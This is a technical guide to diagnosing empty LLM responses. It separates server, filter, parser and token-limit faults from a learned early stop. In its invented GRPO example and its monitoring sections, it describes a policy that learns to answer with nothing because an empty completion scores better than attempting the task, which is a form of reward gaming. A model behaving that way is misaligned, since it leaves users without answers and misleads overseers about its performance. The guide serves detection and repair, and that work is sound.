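A user sees the same blank answer whether the model emitted an EOS token at once or the surrounding software discarded everything the model wrote. Developers need to find the cause before they change anything, because a new server setting won't lower a stop probability that training has raised, and retraining won't help if the server is misconfigured.

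### How software can blank an answer

vLLM, a widely used inference engine (a program for running trained models), leaves out special tokens by default when it turns a completion back into text. A completion made up of any special tokens, not only the EOS token, therefore becomes an empty string.

Developers can also give the engine stop strings, which are pieces of ordinary text that end generation. By default, vLLM removes the stop string from the output. If a developer uses a blank line as the stop string to keep answers to one paragraph, and the model opens its answer with a blank line, the engine stops there and returns nothing, although the model never emitted an EOS token. Reinforcement learning can trigger this fault indirectly by teaching the model to open with a blank line. That habit would be harmless without that stop string, but here the result looks like a learned early stop.

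Token limits are a common cause of cut-off responses in reasoning models, which write out their working before the answer. Many services hide the working but count it towards the limit. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says a response can reach the limit before it contains any visible text. The service then returns the status "incomplete" with the reason "max_output_tokens". OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first, because the working can take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands. The default limit in vLLM's sampling settings is 16 tokens.

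The reported status isn't always reliable. In *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, a user reported that with a limit of 200 tokens, an answer was cut off but had the status "complete" and no reason given. In *Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API*, another user got no output at all, though the service sometimes reported success. The user traced the problem to the token limit after noticing that the stalled responses always used exactly 2,048 tokens, and raising the limit solved it.

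Safety filters can stop an answer without causing an error. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that when a safety classifier blocks a response, the service returns a successful response with the stop reason "refusal". An application that checks only for errors would miss the refusal. OpenAI's *Cancel a response* lists "content_filter" as another reason a response may be incomplete.

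A blank response can also come from the parser, which sorts the model's raw output into reasoning, text for the user and tool calls. A response that contains only a tool call, which is a request to run another program such as a calculator, correctly has no text. But a faulty parser might label the answer as reasoning, and an application might then replace the missing text with an empty string.

OpenAI describes a related fault that could make answers nearly empty. Its GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 models can send short progress messages before the final answer, and labels distinguish the two. If an application drops the labels when it sends the conversation back to the model, a progress message can be mistaken for the final answer.

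A malformed prompt can also cause an early stop. If a chat template mistakenly adds an end-of-turn token after the marker that opens the model's turn, the reply already looks finished. The model may then emit an EOS token immediately, even if reinforcement learning did not change its stop probabilities on correct prompts.

### Empty replies from Claude and Gemini

Anthropic reports that its Claude models sometimes return two or three tokens with no content and the stop reason "end_turn", which marks a normal ending. This typically happens after Claude receives a tool result.

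Anthropic traces these replies to two patterns in the messages. In one, the developer adds text directly after each tool result. The history then shows the user speaking after every result, so Claude ends its turn to fit the pattern. In the other, the developer sends Claude's finished reply back without adding anything. Anthropic advises against resending the request unchanged. It recommends correcting the messages first and adding a new user message, such as "Please continue", only if that fails.

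The model does end these blank responses itself, so checking the raw tokens alone would not distinguish them from stops caused by a bad reward. Anthropic doesn't attribute them to reinforcement learning, and its explanation could apply to any model that continues patterns in its context. If correcting the messages makes the blank responses disappear, there is little reason to retrain.

The evidence on Google's Gemini models is much weaker, because it comes from user reports, and no cause has been established. In *Gemini 3.0/2.5 API returns HTTP 200 with empty content*, Haojia_Gu reported intermittent responses that used about 1,500 tokens, apparently all for reasoning, and contained no text. The finish reason was "STOP", which normally indicates an ordinary ending. Someone in the thread suggested that another user with the same symptom loosen the safety settings, but nobody reported whether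 that helped.

A similar report, *Gemini 3 Pro Preview returns 0 text parts*, gives more detailed token counts. The response used 1,737 reasoning tokens under a limit of 65,536, so the limit was probably not the cause. The service also counted 2,945 output tokens. These don't include the reasoning tokens, because the prompt, output and reasoning counts add up exactly to the reported total. If the model had emitted an EOS token straight after its reasoning, there would have been almost no output tokens. Their absence from the returned text suggests a filter, a parser or a tool call, and the request did include a search tool. In Haojia_Gu's case, the model may still have emitted an EOS token straight after its reasoning.

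Other Gemini users described different circumstances:

- In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview*, the blanks occurred on code changes from well-known open-source projects. The user suspected a filter that gave no reason.
- In *Gemini-3-pro-preview with reasoning token = 0 and no response*, the model used no reasoning tokens at all. This happened more often when the prompt contradicted itself, and rewording the prompt could solve it.
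- In *Gemini API with 2.5 flash model no longer supports PDFs with empty* pages, a single blank page in a document led to an empty response with the block reason "OTHER".
- In *Gemini API Empty Response Bug Report*, five particular files came back empty. The user later suspected that a temperature of zero had caused reasoning so long that it used up the limit.

In the last thread, a respondent named Logan, apparently from Google, wrote that the service should practically never return an empty response, only a correct answer or an error. The reports probably have several causes, which users can't tell apart from outside the service. According to Microsoft's documentation for its agent-training tool Agent-lightning, even OpenAI's public API provides token counts and log-probabilities but not token IDs. Developers who run their own model can check much more.

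### Reading the raw tokens

The easiest check is to read the token IDs and the stop reason before any software converts the output to text. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes a setting, available since version 0.10.2, that returns the exact IDs of the prompt and the completion.

Converting saved text back into tokens may not recover the tokens the model generated. The model may have written "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", while the conversion produces "HAV" and "ING". A tool-call parser may also change the spacing or repair mistakes. If the software has removed the EOS token, the text contains no trace of it.

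If the completion consists of a single EOS token, the model stopped immediately, but the cause is still unknown. If it contains ordinary text that never reached the screen, even just a blank line, the cause is a stop string, a filter, a parser or the application. If it reached the length limit without an EOS token, it was cut off. If there are no tokens at all, the request probably failed or a filter blocked it before generation began.

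The prompt should end with the marker that opens the model's turn, with no end-of-turn token after it. In each row of a training log, only the first EOS token matters, because the rest may be padding.

### Comparing stop probabilities

When the model did emit the EOS token, the developer can compare the model's stop probability with the reference model's. This takes one pass of each network over the same prompt and no sampling. vLLM can return the log-probabilities of up to 128 chosen tokens, enough to cover every EOS token on a model's list. The developer converts these to probabilities and adds them to get the stop probability.

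If the stop probability is 0.30 in the trained model and 0.0001 in the reference model, reinforcement learning raised it. If both models give 0.30, the cause is either earlier training or the prompt, and retesting with the prompt's format corrected shows which. If both give 0.0001 but the service returns blanks on 30% of requests, the sampler or other software is at fault.

The comparison requires identical token IDs, because different programs can tokenize the same text differently, and the model's original probabilities. verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a Chinese-language guide to the training library's settings, lists "processed_logprobs" as the default, which means values after the sampler's adjustments. If the sampler enforces a minimum length, the adjusted stop probability at the first position is zero, whatever the model's original probability.

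The relevant stop probability is the one at the position where the output ended, which isn't always the first. If a reasoning model writes 1,500 tokens of working and then no answer, the developer can supply the prompt and the stored working as input, then read the stop probability at the next position. In the run that Zhao and colleagues describe, nearly every completion was "Thought Process:", so the relevant probability came after the colon, and the one at the first position could have been normal.

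Measuring stop probabilities directly also requires much less sampling. A developer would need roughly 250,000 samples to estimate a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about 20%. But one pass over each of a few hundred prompts is enough to see whether the average stop probability has risen tenfold.

### Sampling again

The service's sampling settings can turn a moderate stop probability into a much higher rate of blanks. Suppose the EOS token has a probability of 0.20 at the first position and 40 different opening words have 0.02 each. At a temperature of 1, 20% of completions are empty. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one:

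0.20² / (0.20² + 40 × 0.02²) = 0.04 / 0.056 ≈ 71%

vLLM's min-p filter, set to 0.2, drops every token that is less than 20% as probable as the most likely one. In this example, that removes all 40 opening words, so every completion is empty. The same effect made translation models return empty outputs under exact search.

The developer should therefore sample again at a temperature of 1, with no filters, stop strings or minimum length, and compare the number of empty completions with the stop probabilities. If the average stop probability over 1,000 prompts is 3%, about 30 of 1,000 completions should be empty, and the count will normally fall between 19 and 41. A count of 200 would mean that something besides the model's probabilities is producing empty completions, while a count of zero would suggest that a setting still blocks the EOS token.

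Running the same test in a second inference engine checks the first. The two won't match exactly. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* explains that inference engines favour speed while training software favours numerical precision, so the same weights can produce slightly different outputs. Such differences are usually too subtle to be a likely reason for the rate of blank responses rising from 0.01% to 30%. If only one engine produces many blank responses from identical token IDs, more likely causes are old or damaged weights, an incorrect list of EOS tokens, or leftover sampling settings.

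The developer should then repeat the comparison with text prompts. If the engines' outputs match for token-ID prompts but differ for text prompts, their chat templates probably differ.

### Comparing checkpoints and blocking one stop

If the evidence points to training, the developer can find when the stop probability rose by measuring it on the same prompts at every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). A rise during reinforcement learning supports a learned stop, and it may coincide with a change in the reward or the data. If the probability is equally low at every checkpoint but blank responses began on the day of a server update, the update is the most likely cause.

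This test requires saved checkpoints. By default, verl saves neither checkpoints nor training completions, so developers need to enable saving for both before the run begins.

The last test is to block the EOS token once, at the position where the model would have stopped. For an empty completion, setting the minimum number of tokens to 1 in vLLM does this. vLLM's similar "ignore_eos" setting doesn't work for this test because it lets the model emit the EOS token and then continue, so the new text follows an ending and doesn't show what the model would have answered if it hadn't stopped.

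If the continuation is a sensible answer, the model can still do the task, and the damage mostly affects when it stops. If the continuation is nonsense, or the model stops again one token later, that suggests a wider collapse.

Blocking the EOS token can also help identify a bad reward. The sampler then produces the non-empty completions the policy would have written had it continued, and their average reward is the V in the formula for a single choice between stopping and continuing. The developer can grade a few hundred of these completions, grade an empty string on the same prompts, and compare the average rewards. The comparison is most relevant with a checkpoint from just before the stop probability rose, because the final policy's continuations may have deteriorated since then.

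| Check | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Raw tokens | Only an EOS token | The model stopped at once |
| Raw tokens | Ordinary text, even just a blank line | A stop string, filter, parser or application removed it |
| Raw tokens | As many tokens as the limit, no EOS token | The limit cut off the completion |
| Stop probability | High only in the trained model | Reinforcement learning raised it |
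| Stop probability | High in both models | Earlier training or a malformed prompt |
| Stop probability | Low in both models | A fault in the sampler or other software |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | Far fewer blanks than in the service | The service's sampling settings add blanks |
| Second engine, same token IDs | Blanks in only one engine | Faulty weights or settings in that engine |
| Checkpoints | Rise during training | A learned stop |
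| EOS token blocked once | Sensible answers | The model can still do the task |
| EOS token blocked once | Nonsense or another stop | A wider collapse |

### An invented example

Suppose a team trains a model with GRPO to answer maths questions, and 60 of the first 1,000 replies after release are blank. The service samples at temperature 1 without filtering out any tokens. These numbers are made up.

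The raw tokens show that 25 of the 60 blank replies consist of a blank line and no EOS token. The service uses a blank line as its stop string, so it ended each of these replies before the answer began. After the team removes the stop string, those 25 prompts get full answers. The other 35 replies consist of a single EOS token.

Over the same 1,000 prompts, the average stop probability at the first position is 3.3% in the trained model and 0.02% in the reference model. Sampling again gives 31 empty responses, and a second engine gives 36. Both counts are close to the expected 33, so the sampler is working and the trained model does stop this often.

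The average is 0.02% at the start of training, 0.03% at step 100, 0.2% at step 200 and 3.3% at step 300. The team loads the checkpoint from step 200, blocks the EOS token at the first position and generates 500 answers to training problems, of which 110 are correct and 390 are wrong. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the average reward is −0.56. An empty string earns 0 because the checker finds no answer to mark wrong.

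Stopping therefore earned 0.56 more than continuing, which explains the rise. The team changes the score for an empty completion to −1 and restarts from step 100, before the stop probability had risen much. If they had retrained without reading the raw tokens, the stop string would still have left about 2.5% of replies blank.

### Monitoring a training run

Developers can catch most of this earlier by logging more than the mean length. Hugging Face's GRPO trainer records the mean, minimum and maximum length of all completions, the same three figures for completions that end in an EOS token, and the share of completions that hit the length limit. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.trainer.verl.utils*, from another training toolkit, also records the mean, minimum and maximum length and a clip ratio. None of these figures gives the share of near-empty completions.

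Mean completion length is a poor way to detect empty completions. If 0.5% of completions are empty and the rest average 400 tokens, the mean falls only to 398. The minimum length drops to one token, but it does so whether one completion is empty or 200 are.

The number of empty completions is far more informative. If each completion has a 0.5% chance of being empty, a batch of 512 has a 92% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.995⁵¹²) and contains about 2.6 on average. At a normal rate of 0.01%, the chance of at least one is only 5%. An alarm triggered by two or more empty completions would go off in about 73% of batches at the higher rate and roughly one in 800 at the lower rate.

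Low percentiles of answer length are better than the mean for spotting a minority of short but non-empty answers. If a tenth of the answers shrink from 400 tokens to 10, the mean falls to 361, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation, but the fifth percentile, the length below which the shortest 5% fall, drops to 10.

The mean length can also change little when some completions get longer and others get shorter. Suppose the limit is 1,024 tokens, 10% of completions hit it, and the others average 500. If the share at the limit rises to 40% and the average for the others falls to 150, the overall mean only falls from about 552 to 500. Hugging Face's separate mean for completions that end in an EOS token would show the drop from 500 to 150.

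Counting tokens isn't enough to catch stock phrases, because a stock phrase can be longer than a correct one-word answer. Also logging the most common completion in each batch, and its share of the batch, would have exposed the collapse that Zhao and colleagues describe, without a list of suspicious phrases. Prompts that properly call for short answers need their own baseline.

Two further measurements help to explain an alarm. Comparing the average reward of near-empty completions with that of the rest shows directly whether the grader favours them. Tracking the stop probability on a fixed set of prompts every few steps can reveal a rise while empty completions are still rare. In the earlier calculation, the policy went from a 0.01% rate of empty completions to 50%, and about 90% of the updates came before the rate reached 0.1%. At that point the stop probability would have risen tenfold,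 but a batch of 512 would contain an empty completion only 40% of the time.

Validation accuracy can reveal the problem too late. In the run on a single geometry problem, most of the drop in response length came before accuracy fell. verl uses greedy decoding for validation by default but samples at a temperature of 1 in training, so validation can show no blank responses while training produces many.

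### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Retrying can fix an occasional blank response, but it can also hide a learned early stop. In Bryan_Hughes's thread *Gemini 2.5 Pro with empty response.text*, a user reported that rerunning a prompt sometimes helped after a few attempts. If a model has learned to stop at once 30% of the time on every prompt, three retries reduce the rate of blanks that users see to 0.8% (0.3⁴), while the service makes about 42% more requests. If the blanks are concentrated on particular prompts instead, as with the five files in the Gemini report, retries add more requests and remove fewer blanks.

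Retries do more harm inside a training loop. If the code replaces each empty completion before the grader scores it, the policy never receives a low reward for stopping, much as with a forced minimum length. The stop probability then stays high even though the logs look normal.

Mistaking a serving fault for a learned stop can also make the fault worse. Suppose responses are blank because the model's reasoning uses up the token limit, but the developer blames early EOS tokens and adds a penalty for short completions. The model learns to write more, so more completions reach the limit and more responses are blank. The right repair would have been to raise the limit or teach the model to reason more briefly.

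Blank answers can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose one reasoning model solves 80% of the problems it finishes but hits the token limit on a quarter of the test and leaves those answers blank, while another always finishes and solves 65%. If blanks are marked wrong, the first scores 60% and appears worse. With a higher limit, it would overtake the second if it solved more than a fifth of the problems it had left blank. Evaluators can reveal this by reporting how many answers were blank and how many of those were due to an EOS token, the token limit or a filter.
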